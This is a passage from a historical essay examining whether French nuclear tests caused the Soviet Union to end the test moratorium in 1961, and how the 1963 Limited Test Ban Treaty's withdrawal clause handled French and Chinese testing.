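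Khrushchev gave Kennedy a different assurance in Vienna on 3 and 4 June, that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, the same. Taken literally, this left France out, although Tsarapkin had made Soviet restraint depend on France less than three weeks earlier. Khrushchev may have been speaking loosely, or he may have thought the French condition too obvious to repeat. Kennedy had some reason to think that only an American test would end the Soviet suspension.

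Khrushchev also gave Kennedy an aide-mémoire, a written summary of the Soviet position on testing. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet Union implied in the document that it would drop the troika if the powers settled the test ban together with general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of armies as well as weapons. The Soviet government later described the document the same way, and neither description mentions France.

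### The announcement of 30 August

TASS, the Soviet news agency, broadcast the decision to resume testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, already 31 August in Moscow. American officials had learned of the decision through intelligence channels and begun drafting a reply, which the White House released about two hours after the broadcast, according to the U.S. State Department. The White House (1961) predicted "deepest concern and resentment throughout the world" and warned of fallout and nuclear war.

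The full Russian text is in *Письмо Постоянного Представителя Союза Советских Социалистических Республик от 14 сентября 1961 г* (1961), a letter from Zorin, the Soviet representative at the United Nations. It is fifteen pages long, with about an eighth devoted to France and slightly more to the German question. Only one paragraph is specifically about West Berlin, and in it the Soviet government calls the arrival of more American and British troops a provocation.

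The drafters gave France and Germany nearly equal space but used them for different purposes. They cited Germany to explain why the Soviet Union needed stronger weapons, and France to explain why it no longer had to hold back from testing them. On the first page, they tied their decision to Western threats of war over a Soviet peace treaty with East Germany. They reached France only about halfway through, after complaints about disarmament, the Geneva talks and American work on a neutron bomb.

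Just before the French passage, the drafters accused the United States of being about to start underground tests and looking for a pretext, repeating a complaint from July 1960. They then turned to France, which had exploded one device after another while the Soviet Union refrained from testing. They wrote that France "continues to do this" despite the United Nations' appeal, public protests and Soviet warnings, although France had not tested for four months.

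The drafters asked British and American readers to imagine that Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, had tested thermonuclear weapons while every other power refrained. They argued that NATO would not have tolerated this, and that nobody could therefore expect the Soviet Union to tolerate French tests.

The comparison with a Czechoslovak bomb was the drafters' best argument, because Western governments would almost certainly have blamed Moscow for one. Soviet leaders had applied similar reasoning to themselves in 1959, when they told China that a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon a ban. But Czechoslovakia was a poor comparison with France, because its government could hardly have tested a bomb against Soviet wishes, whereas de Gaulle regularly defied Washington. China would have been a closer parallel, since its main ally could not control its bomb programme either, but using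 it would have weakened the suggestion that a great power is responsible for whatever its allies do.

They admitted that the French explosions were still fairly small, but said that the political effect was far more dangerous. The blast wave, they said, had reached Geneva and swept the test-ban proposals off the table. The proposals were in fact still under discussion. The three delegates had met as usual on the day of the announcement, and Dean had offered new concessions two days earlier.

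The drafters also blamed Washington and London for encouraging France instead of restraining it, and cited their refusal to support a General Assembly resolution against testing. Both had indeed opposed the resolution of November 1959, but in December 1960 Britain voted for two resolutions asking the nuclear powers to continue the moratorium. The United States abstained on both.

More surprisingly, the Soviet government also blamed countries that had supported the resolution against the French tests. It said they had in effect accepted France's defiance and bore some responsibility for the new arms race. Several African governments had by then taken real measures against France, including Nigeria, which had expelled the French ambassador. Khrushchev, by contrast, who was de Gaulle's guest when Blanche exploded, had done little more than state his disapproval.

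A few pages before condemning France for testing, the Soviet government made an argument in the announcement that was close to the French case for it. It predicted that countries without thermonuclear weapons would try to build them despite any test ban, and that their arguments would be hard to answer. These countries could not be expected to do nothing while others stockpiled bombs based on tests already done. The drafters wanted to show that a test ban was worthless without disarmament, as Moch had told the United Nations in 1959.

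### The "common pool"

On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed that the three powers stop atmospheric testing at once, without international inspection. Their delegates read the proposal at Geneva the next day, and Tsarapkin answered by reading out the August announcement.

Czechoslovakia, the country in the Soviet comparison, supported the Soviet Union in a note to the United Nations. In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 5 September 1961 from the Permanent Mission of Czechoslovakia* (1961), its government complained that the United States and Britain had done nothing to make France stop, despite repeated Soviet appeals, and had supported it while ignoring serious Soviet warnings. It also claimed that "the Western Powers" had never stopped their test explosions. Only France had tested during the moratorium, so the claim was true only if a French test counted as a test by all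 of them. On that reading, the Soviet pledge of 1959 had lapsed when France tested Bleue. The Soviet government neither made this argument nor mentioned the pledge in the passage on France in its own announcement.

Khrushchev rejected the Western proposal on 9 September. In the newspaper text of his reply, *Заявление Председателя Совета Министров СССР Н. С. Хрущева* (1961), he noted that the proposal named only three nuclear powers and asked, "And what about France?" The question was fair, because the ban would have stopped the three powers from carrying out the only kind of test France had carried out so far, while leaving France free to continue. He also wrote that France had made clear it would not consider itself bound by any obligation to stop testing.

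Earlier in the reply, Khrushchev had repeated Tsarapkin's charge from March in stronger terms. He wrote that the United States and Britain were holding up the improvement of Soviet weapons by negotiating, while France exploded one device after another. As proof, he cited the US-French agreement on military nuclear cooperation, which Kennedy had just approved. He said only the gullible could still believe that France acted alone, and concluded that the results of any NATO country's tests went into a "common imperialist NATO pool" (*kotyol*, literally "cauldron").

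In the same reply, Khrushchev claimed the right to carry out as many test explosions as the Western powers had. The Soviet government had made the same claim in October 1958, when it counted only American and British tests. Khrushchev now included France's four tests, but they added little to a Western total already far above the Soviet one, and he could have made the same demand without them.

Moscow Radio returned to the subject on 6 October, in a broadcast that The Press' *New Russian Test Biggest Yet* (1961) quotes. It said that experts had supposed during the moratorium that France shared its results with its allies, and that the new agreement "reveals that this was so". It argued that if the Americans gave France secrets, France would surely not keep its own "box of secrets" closed. That morning the Soviet Union had set off what the French Atomic Energy Commission described as the most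 powerful explosion yet detected.

### Whether France tested for NATO

The Soviet argument combined three claims that rest on different evidence. One was that France tested on behalf of its alliance, but de Gaulle wanted the bomb so that France would depend less on the United States. France's allies did protect it from criticism, though this does not show that they asked it to test. In December 1960, for example, the United States and Britain abstained on an Irish resolution at the United Nations against the further spread of nuclear weapons because of French objections, as Jacobson and Stein report.

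Jacobson and Stein reject the charge because the French devices were simple, while American and British designers needed to test much more advanced ones. They think the Soviet government clearly knew the charge was false, since its instruments must have picked up enough to show the difference. They take the concern behind the charge more seriously, because a French nuclear force would add to NATO's strength whatever France's reasons for building one, and later French devices might be advanced enough to interest France's allies.

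### Whether the results reached Washington

Soviet officials made the second claim more confidently over time, although the evidence for it hardly improved. In March 1961 Tsarapkin spoke of what France could do for its allies. By May he asserted that they benefited from French results. The August announcement left the claim out, but Khrushchev made it again in September, now as a certainty, and Moscow Radio treated it as proven in October.

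The agreement the Soviet Union cited could not prove that France had handed over secrets during the moratorium, since the two governments signed it only after all four French tests and it was not yet in force. Moscow Radio's point about the future was reasonable, since an ally that receives secrets may well offer some in return. But that was not evidence that France had already done so, and no known document shows that it had.

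The Western denials were hard to verify, though. In the dispute over Vela, the Americans could offer to open their devices for inspection, but they had no comparable way to show that they had not received information from France. Soviet leaders who distrusted the Americans could continue to suspect an exchange, and propagandists to allege one.

### Whether restraint was unequal

The third claim, that the moratorium restrained the Soviet Union more than its opponents, does not depend on the other two, and it is correct by a simple count of tests. During the moratorium, NATO countries carried out four tests, and there is no public evidence that any Soviet ally, or the Soviet Union itself after November 1958, carried out any.

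The military imbalance was much smaller. France still had no operational nuclear force, and its tests did not show that any American or British weapon had improved. The imbalance had also existed for eighteen months, since February 1960, and for most of that time the Soviet government had not claimed that it justified new Soviet tests.

The Soviet response was also out of proportion to the complaint. By 6 October the French had counted eighteen explosions in the new Soviet series, more than four times the number France had carried out in fourteen months. They estimated the seventeenth at several megatons and the eighteenth at up to twice that, which would mean the eighteenth alone released dozens of times as much energy as the whole Gerboise series.

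### Stelle's answer

Charles Stelle, the acting American representative at Geneva, replied on 9 September, after Tsarapkin had read out Khrushchev's rejection. He recalled that the Soviet Union had threatened on 15 May to resume testing if France continued, and pointed out that France had not tested since. He also thought that Moscow's decision to test explained why the Soviet delegates had been so obstructive that year.

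His first point was strong because he judged the Soviet government by its own condition. Tsarapkin had said that further French tests might oblige it to resume testing. France had conducted none since, and in August the drafters got around this by writing that France was still testing. They could truthfully have argued that France intended to continue. American officials themselves expected French underground tests to begin in October. But Tsarapkin's condition was an actual explosion. If the Soviet Union had waited another ten weeks, until France exploded Agate in the Hoggar on 7 November, it could have said that France had ignored its warning.

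## Whether the French tests caused the Soviet return to testing

The Soviet government's public complaints about France in August 1961 cannot settle whether the French tests drove it to resume testing, because it would have made the same complaints if the tests were only a pretext. If the Soviet Union would have resumed at about the same time had France stopped testing, the French explosions did not cause the resumption, even if Khrushchev sincerely resented them.

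### From Verte to September

France did not test between Verte, on 25 April 1961, and the start of the Soviet series on 1 September. If the French tests caused the Soviet return to testing, Soviet leaders were reacting either to the four tests already carried out or to tests they expected.

American officials later tried to work out when the Soviet preparations had begun. On 22 November 1961, Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, briefed a committee of senior officials. According to the minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he thought the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring but had probably not begun the heavy build-up in the north until July. Soviet designers had been working hard since 1958.

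The Soviet design work cannot have been a response to France, because it began more than a year before Gerboise Bleue. Nor does it prove that the Soviet Union always meant to break the moratorium, since American designers had also kept working. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, wrote to Kennedy that the AEC's laboratories had taken the results of their 1958 tests about as far as they could without new experiments.

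The timing of the logistical preparations is harder to interpret. "Spring" could mean before or after Verte, and three French tests had already taken place by then. A government exasperated by France might have started preparing then, but so might one that expected a confrontation over Berlin or wanted to be ready if the Americans tested first.

Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists on 10 July that the Soviet Union would resume testing, 53 days before the first explosion. In April the AEC had informally estimated that after a decision to test, it would need about ten weeks to test an existing weapon and about a year to test major improvements. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, gave these figures in a memorandum printed in the Office of the Historian's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. Unless Soviet engineers could work much faster than American ones, they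 had started preparing before 10 July. American intelligence agencies reached a similar view in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), writing that "contingent" preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months.

A government can make contingent preparations without having decided to test. But Soviet officials were probably already arranging a series when Tsarapkin warned about further French tests on 15 May, so he may have been preparing an excuse or making a threat that his government was getting ready to carry out. The Soviet build-up grew heavier in July, even though France had not tested again.

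The Soviet position at Geneva had also hardened before Verte. According to the U.S. State Department, the American delegation reported on 21 April that the Soviet side had not changed its position in "even the most minute particular" since the conference reopened in March. McCloy thought Soviet negotiators were avoiding a treaty, but he did not expect them to break the moratorium. He thought they most likely wanted it to last into the wider disarmament talks due on 31 July, because the United States would then find it harder to resume testing. Either McCloy misread Soviet intentions or the Soviet leaders had not yet decided in April whether to resume testing.

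### Four small explosions and one very large one

Published yields for the four French Gerboise tests add up to between 65.7 kilotons (60 + 3 + 2 + 0.7) and 78.2 kilotons (70 + 4 + 3 + 1.2). On 30 October 1961, a Soviet bomber dropped a bomb of about 50 megatons, or 50,000 kilotons, over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It was the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded, and it released about 640 to 760 times as much energy as the four French tests combined.

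The comparison with the one bomb gives a minimum, because the ratio for the full Soviet series is higher. Scoville told the committee in November that Washington could announce "almost fifty" Soviet shots. Seaborg gave Kennedy a figure for their total yield, but the government has not declassified it in his published letter.

The difference in scale does not by itself rule out the French tests as the cause, because a government that has decided to end a moratorium has no reason to keep its tests as small as those of the country that provoked it. What the Soviet Union tested is better evidence. Scoville thought it had tested everything it had and would need at least six to nine months to get anything else ready. The first shots his analysts examined showed only moderate improvements, but later ones were more significant. Seaborg told the same meeting that the Soviet Union seemed to have caught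 up with the United States in some aspects of thermonuclear technology and perhaps passed it.

Soviet designers had evidently accumulated many untested ideas over three years. They would have done so whatever France did, and they had more reason to ask for tests each year. A 50-megaton bomb would not have solved any military problem that the French devices posed.

### What Khrushchev told his scientists

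Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, attended the Kremlin meeting of 10 July. He had worried about fallout since 1957 and had already seen Khrushchev end one suspension of testing in the autumn of 1958, when the United States and Britain were still testing but France had not yet exploded a bomb. Sakharov later wrote that Khrushchev's order to prepare for that autumn's Soviet tests was a political decision that took no account of technical needs.

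Sakharov described the 1961 meeting in a 1974 autobiographical essay published in The New York Review of Books. The scientists learned that they were to prepare tests to "bolster up the new policy of the USSR on the German question". Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note objecting that new tests would undermine the talks on a test ban and disarmament, and would start another round of the arms race. Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he said that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists.

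Sakharov told the story again in his memoirs, which sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* quotes at length. In this version Khrushchev started calmly, turned red and spoke for half an hour or more. He said that the Soviet Union could not allow itself to carry out fewer tests than the United States, and that it had to conduct its policy "from a position of strength", though it did not advertise this.

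Khrushchev does not give the French tests as a reason in either account. He was speaking to people who built his bombs and would obey him anyway, so he had less need of a respectable argument than he did in public. Sakharov's objection, as he recalled it, does not mention France either. If the scientists had heard that French testing was the problem, their obvious reply would have been that he should first press France to stop.

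Sakharov wrote down his testimony at least thirteen years later, and he was not one of the leaders who made the decision. He linked the new German policy to the Berlin Wall, which East Germany began to build only in August, so his account includes some hindsight. Descriptions of his objection also vary. According to sakharov.space, he warned that new tests would help the United States improve its weapons, while the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* reports that he argued they would yield little technically. He could have made both points, but historians cannot treat his account as a word-for-word record. Khrushchev may also have discussed France with his political colleagues and seen no reason to raise it with physicists.

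PRoAtom, a Russian outlet that covers the nuclear industry, gives more weight to the weapons themselves. It dates the final decision to July 1961, when the heads of the KB-11 weapons laboratory told Khrushchev that they could develop a 100-megaton bomb. This account is less reliable than a document from the time, but Sakharov gives the same month. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who wanted to frighten the West over Berlin would have welcomed an offer of the largest bomb in the world.

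### What he told McCloy and Nehru

On 26 July 1961, sixteen days after the Kremlin meeting, Khrushchev met McCloy. According to the Soviet *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), available in translation from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev said that his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions for it. He said he had told them that the Americans might test first "and thereby help us". He also recalled telling Kennedy in Vienna that the Soviet Union would follow if the United States began testing.

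Khrushchev concealed from McCloy that he had already announced new tests to his scientists. But his remark about American help seems sincere, because if the United States had tested first, it would have taken the blame and he could have gone ahead with the series he was preparing. The condition he repeated to McCloy also concerned American tests, as it had in Vienna, not French ones. The following day he attacked Kennedy's recent speech calling for more armaments, according to the summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

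In early September, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, came to Moscow with Nkrumah to deliver an appeal from the Belgrade conference. On 6 September, Nehru told Khrushchev that the new Soviet tests had been a blow to world opinion. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev answers that he had no choice. He says that the Soviet Union had proposed a peace treaty with Germany, that the West had responded with threats of war, and that he could either capitulate or show his strength.

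Khrushchev brought up France only later, when he retorted that he was surprised people were appealing to the Soviet Union and not to the French, who were testing and did not plan to stop. He also included French tests when he complained that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as the Western countries. Nkrumah, who had campaigned against the Sahara tests for two years, had joined the meeting by then and would probably have been very willing to blame France, but Khrushchev's main explanation for resuming tests was Germany.

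The next day Khrushchev gave France a larger part in his explanation. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records him offering to explain the "thought process" behind the decision. He said France had kept testing during the Geneva talks and ignored the United Nations, while the world public stayed calm. His government, he said, could not have accepted American inspection, which he called espionage, even if it had agreed to stop testing. He also said other countries would build bombs and test them as France had. If the existing powers objected, these countries would ask why they should respect a monopoly, and he would have no convincing answer. He concluded, "This is what we were guided by when making our decision."

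This is the best evidence that the French tests influenced the decision itself, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Khrushchev was defending an unpopular act to a neutral leader who had criticised it the day before, and he used much the same arguments as in his government's public announcement. He was also unreliable about his own plans. Less than eight weeks before the 50-megaton explosion, he assured Nehru that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. He may have changed his mind, though the day before he gave that assurance he had spoken of bombs of "several dozen" megatons. His claim that nobody had protested against the French tests was also untrue, since Nkrumah had done so.

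Even taken at face value, his explanation does not show that France was decisive. He objected to inspection regardless of what France did. His worry about the spread of nuclear weapons extended to Israel and Sweden, which he expected to build bombs if the powers did not disarm. If France had stopped testing, it would have removed only one example of the problem he described.

### The American estimate of 7 September

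On the day of that second conversation, American intelligence agencies completed SNIE 11-11-61, a secret estimate of why the Soviet Union had resumed testing. The CIA, the AEC, and the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed forces took part. They named two main motives, one concerning weapons and the other Berlin.

The analysts thought the most urgent weapons need was probably anti-missile defence. Soviet designers also wanted to test very large warheads, small light ones, and designs that used less nuclear material. These needs had grown with time, and Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing them. The analysts believed that in early 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing first and so take the blame. By July or August the Americans still had not decided to test, and the Soviet Union had to choose whether to go ahead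 alone.

The political reason for the Soviet tests was the Berlin crisis. Since midsummer Soviet leaders had displayed new aircraft, stopped reducing their army and increased the defence budget, but the West had not changed its position. Nuclear tests would be a more forceful show of strength. The analysts thought it very unlikely that newly tested designs could become usable weapons within the next few months, so during the crisis the tests would mainly be a means of intimidation. They dated the Soviet decision to resume testing to late July.

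The analysts also considered the timing of the announcement. The Belgrade conference was about to meet and would probably condemn any return to testing, so Moscow may have preferred to act first. The new Western proposals at Geneva in late August may also have hurried the announcement, since neutral governments were likely to welcome them. In three pages on motives and timing, the analysts discussed China, the neutral countries and the United Nations, but never mentioned France.

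Some of the analysts' judgements hold up well. They predicted that the Soviet Union would soon set off a very large thermonuclear device, perhaps larger than any it had tested before, and it did. Khrushchev told Nehru that the first three explosions had been of small anti-missile and anti-aircraft bombs, which supports what the analysts wrote about missile defence. His remark to McCloy supports their guess that he had hoped the Americans would test first, but they may have read McCloy's report of that conversation, in which case the remark is not independent evidence for their guess.

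The estimate's date for the decision was probably too late. If Khrushchev told his scientists on 10 July, he decided before the milder gestures over Berlin had much time to fail, and before Kennedy's rearmament speech in late July. Berlin can still explain the decision, because Khrushchev and Kennedy had already clashed over Germany in Vienna in early June. But Sakharov's account does not fit the sequence in the estimate, in which Soviet leaders tried one measure after another and then turned to testing.

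The analysts were also writing within a week of the first explosion, without access to Soviet deliberations, and they admitted they did not yet know the purpose of the series. They were not neutral about France either. They had reason to think that France was not testing on America's behalf, which may have led them to dismiss the whole subject as propaganda, including the more reasonable complaint about unequal restraint. Their silence shows that American intelligence did not think the French tests mattered much, but Soviet leaders may have disagreed.

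### How France could have mattered

French testing could have influenced Soviet leaders without directly provoking them, by reducing what they would lose by ending the moratorium. Keeping the moratorium gave them a chance at a treaty and a good reputation, and it helped them refuse China's requests for nuclear aid.

French testing made a test-ban treaty less attractive to the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev already had larger objections to it. Under a treaty that left out France, a NATO country could have gone on improving its bombs while Soviet designers could not test theirs, and each French test would have slightly strengthened the forces facing the Soviet Union. A leader might reasonably have chosen a large series of tests over such a treaty. However, this argument assumes that Khrushchev would otherwise have wanted the treaty. By his own account to Nehru, he rejected its inspection system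 as espionage, and his delegates had spent the spring insisting on the troika, which the United States and Britain would not accept.

The French tests weakened a Soviet argument for Chinese restraint. In 1959 Soviet leaders had warned China that a Chinese test could wreck a test ban. France, an American ally, then tested four times without ending the moratorium, so Chinese leaders could dispute the warning and ask why they should wait when France had not. The CIA analysts thought the Chinese had almost certainly urged Moscow not to conclude a test ban and would use the end of the moratorium to renew their demands for help with a bomb.

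But if Soviet leaders wanted to protect that argument, resuming their own tests was an odd choice, because it weakened their case to China far more than anything France had done. The analysts saw no sign that Moscow had become more willing to help the Chinese programme. Relations with China could explain why the moratorium had become less useful to Khrushchev by 1961, but hardly why he ended it that summer.

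The French tests are most likely to have affected how much political damage the Soviet Union faced for resuming testing. Khrushchev had hoped the Americans would resume first, which suggests he cared who was blamed. When they did not, France was the best substitute because it was a NATO member that had defied the United Nations. Without France, the Soviet government would have had to justify its decision by citing Berlin, disarmament and its suspicions about American underground shots, none of which involved an actual nuclear explosion during the moratorium.

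The excuse does not seem to have worked very well. Besides the shock at Belgrade, Time reported protests by Danish workers, condemnation in Israel and an angry cable to Khrushchev from an anti-nuclear institute in Tokyo. In London, Bertrand Russell's Committee of 100, which usually directed its anger at the United States, sat down on the kerb near the Soviet embassy. The American analysts thought that Moscow had almost certainly expected unfavourable reactions and had accepted them because it also expected fear and louder demands for negotiations. Still, Soviet leaders had to decide based on the political damage they expected, and the French tests may have led them to expect slightly less. That could have decided the matter if the leadership had been evenly divided, but Khrushchev's outburst at Sakharov does not suggest that he hesitated much.

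### Where historians stand

Few historians, if any, argue that the French tests were decisive in the Soviet decision to resume testing. The case that they were rests on Soviet public statements and Khrushchev's second conversation with Nehru.

Jacobson and Stein come closest to taking the Soviet complaint seriously. They reject the charge that France tested for NATO but accept that a French nuclear force could worry Moscow in its own right. They wrote decades before Soviet records became available, so they could only infer Khrushchev's thinking from what his officials said and did.

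Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, states simply that the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, and places the events that followed in the context of the Berlin crisis and the arms race. His sources are archives on British policy, which are better evidence for how Britain responded than for why the Soviet Union acted. The sakharov.space history notes that France had made the moratorium incomplete, but does not connect this to the meeting of 10 July, which it discusses next.

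The evidence from private conversations is more direct, and most of it points to Germany and the weapons designers as the reasons for the Soviet return to testing. The French tests were a real grievance, but Khrushchev appears to have used them mainly as a pretext. He would probably have resumed testing in 1961 without them, perhaps with a weaker justification.

### Evidence that could change the verdict

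To show that a French halt would have saved the moratorium, a historian would need evidence that Soviet leaders considered French testing before they made their decision. Minutes from the spring of 1961 in which party leaders discussed Verte as a reason to prepare a series would be some evidence. An order that made the preparations depend on French conduct would be much stronger, especially if it provided for cancelling them if France gave up testing. So would a private offer to Washington or Paris to extend the moratorium in return for a French halt. No known document contains such an order or offer. Khrushchev had good opportunities to make the offer in Vienna in June and to McCloy in July, but both times he linked his own restraint to American tests.

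The historian would also have to show that the other motives were too weak on their own to explain the Soviet return to testing. That would require evidence that Khrushchev had refused his designers' requests to test until the French tests changed his mind, or that he could have pressed the West over Berlin just as well without nuclear explosions.

France did not test for four months after Verte, yet the Soviet Union continued preparing to test. This is only weak evidence that a French halt would have made no difference, because France was also preparing to test underground and had promised Moscow nothing. A public French commitment to stop might have had an effect that a gap between tests did not, and it would at least have made the August announcement harder to justify.

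To prevent the Soviet return to testing, a French halt would also have had to keep the United States from testing. During his election campaign, Kennedy wrote in a letter of October 1960 that he would consider resuming underground tests if the powers could not agree on a treaty within a reasonable time. McCloy argued for resuming them in a memorandum of April 1961, which is in the Office of the Historian's collection. He wrote that the United States could not check whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret, and that a long moratorium without inspection would weaken the American demand for controls. He did not mention France. The National Security Council discussed his paper on 22 April, three days before Verte, and agreed to prepare for a possible "show-down" at Geneva. If Kennedy had then decided to test, Khrushchev would have had the American explosion he was hoping for.

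## Why the 1963 treaty survived French and Chinese tests

Less than two years after the moratorium ended, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. France and China did not join and together exploded more than 60 devices in the atmosphere over the next 17 years, but no party left the treaty because of these tests.

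### The offer of September 1961

Burr and Montford report that in April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to atmospheric tests, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Kennedy and Macmillan made a similar three-power offer two days after the first Soviet test of September 1961, and gave Khrushchev until 9 September to accept. They did not ask for inspectors because, according to the *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan* (1961), they thought their existing means of detecting atmospheric tests were adequate.

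The Americans planned to tell the French about the offer but not to ask them to join it, according to the State Department's *Circular Telegram 386 to Certain Diplomatic Posts, September 2*. De Gaulle was due to give a press conference on 5 September, so that morning the American ambassador, James Gavin, went to see Couve de Murville, the foreign minister. Gavin reported in *Telegram 1235 from Paris, September 5* that Couve seemed confident de Gaulle would support the offer. Couve said France planned no atmospheric tests in the foreseeable future, and probably none until it was ready to test a hydrogen bomb, which was a long way off.

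About 15 minutes later, Couve told the British ambassador that de Gaulle could not associate himself with the offer, because France might want to test in the atmosphere some day. The two ambassadors compared notes and guessed that Couve had spoken to de Gaulle, or to someone close to him, between the meetings. France had no atmospheric test to cancel, but it wanted to keep the right to hold one later.

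In the *Letter from Amb. Caccia to President Kennedy, September 5*, Macmillan suggested a UN resolution asking all countries to end atmospheric tests, which would have covered France. Four days later, Khrushchev rejected the three-power offer. He objected that it left out France, and also that the West could keep improving its weapons through underground tests, for which he said the Americans had been preparing. According to an American chronology in ICAAD's archive, he called the offer a "dishonest deal".

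After the Soviet series, American officials no longer wanted such a ban either. Seaborg argued that underground testing was too slow and difficult, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the United States could not fully catch up without atmospheric tests. De Gaulle sympathised, and in February 1962 he approved of Britain's decision to let the Americans test at Christmas Island in the Pacific, according to a summary of the *Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand on the question of nuclear weapons* (1962). Burr and Montford report that the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

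### What the negotiators said about outsiders

The three powers returned to the idea in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on a text within ten days. Averell Harriman negotiated for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Gromyko for the Soviet Union. The Soviet draft had listed France as an original signatory. According to the U.S. State Department, Khrushchev dropped this provision after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later.

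The negotiators' hardest argument about countries outside the treaty was over the right to withdraw. Gromyko wanted no withdrawal clause, but Harriman said the Senate might reject a treaty without one. In the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Hailsham observes that both sides had already stated reservations, the Soviet Union about France and the United States about China. These reservations could not stay secret, so he thought it better to include a limited right of withdrawal in the treaty.

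Two days later, Harriman proposed that a party could withdraw only if a nuclear explosion had occurred in one of the prohibited environments. He also wanted a time limit, so that no government could cite an explosion in the distant past to justify leaving. Gromyko objected that this wording pointed at possible violators and that any state could leave whenever its supreme interests required. Harriman answered that he was thinking of countries other than the three negotiating powers. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Gromyko still refused to mention explosions. He preferred broader language that would cover them, and added that "all of us would understand that this is what is referred to".

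They settled the matter on 22 July by changing the English translation but not the Russian text. "Extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events", and the treaty's "contents" became its "subject matter". Under Article IV of the final text, as reproduced in the Sri Lanka Navy's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere 1963* (1963), a party may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that such events have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. The final text omits the earlier time limit on past explosions.

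A French or Chinese test could therefore justify withdrawal, but each party would judge for itself whether it did. This left the Soviet government almost as much freedom as its 1959 pledge about "the Western Powers" had. Gromyko quickly claimed that freedom, saying, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, that if France refused to join and kept testing, his government would wish to "re-examine" the situation.

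In a private session afterwards, he called France a "special case" because it was a nuclear power, though perhaps not a very important one. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko intended to issue a public warning about French tests before the treaty took effect, but had no text yet. The three powers therefore signed knowing that France could give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty, as it had with the moratorium in 1961.

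### Kennedy's approach to de Gaulle

Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to give France the technology it would otherwise gain from testing, so that French tests would not give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against this in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*. He doubted that a French test would drive the Soviet Union out. He thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to keep nuclear weapons from China and Germany, and to turn opinion in poorer countries against China. Ball expected that Khrushchev would not give up these advantages over a French explosion, and would struggle to convince anyone that the test had jeopardised Soviet supreme interests. He predicted that France would take the blame: "The rotten eggs would fall, with considerable precision, on France."

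Ball thought giving France nuclear help would endanger the treaty much more than French tests would. He expected the Soviet Union to accuse Washington of bad faith and China to press Moscow for similar help. West Germans would see France rewarded for defiance while they gave up their own chance of a bomb by signing the treaty. He also saw little benefit for the United States, since de Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons partly so he could act against American wishes.

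Kennedy still asked de Gaulle to postpone a decision. His letter reached the Élysée, the French president's office, on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle* said the United States would "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, had suggested describing the help on offer more precisely, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that Kennedy preferred to keep the wording vague.

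The vagueness hid a condition that de Gaulle was unlikely to accept. Time's *Cold War* reported that Washington would share nuclear know-how if France accepted some form of multilateral deterrent, a nuclear force run jointly with allies. De Gaulle had publicly refused to put French weapons into such a force on 14 January 1963, according to Martin's *Untying the Gaullian Knot* (2014). On 1 August Kennedy told reporters that he recognised France as a nuclear power, a point on which Eisenhower's staff had been evasive in 1960. His only reply had been de Gaulle's remarks at a press conference on 29 July, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*. A week later Ball advised against a further offer. According to a summary of his *Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy* (1963), Ball suggested that de Gaulle would accept help only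 without political conditions.

Besides his fear of conditions, de Gaulle had a technical reason to refuse. Burrows and colleagues, citing a former French atomic official, report that de Gaulle thought French weapons were not advanced enough for France to test only underground. France had been testing underground in Algeria since late 1961, but it still had no hydrogen bomb, and Couve had already told Gavin that France would probably want atmospheric tests to develop one. The treaty would therefore have hindered France more than the three powers, which had tested hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere for years.

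### The tests that followed

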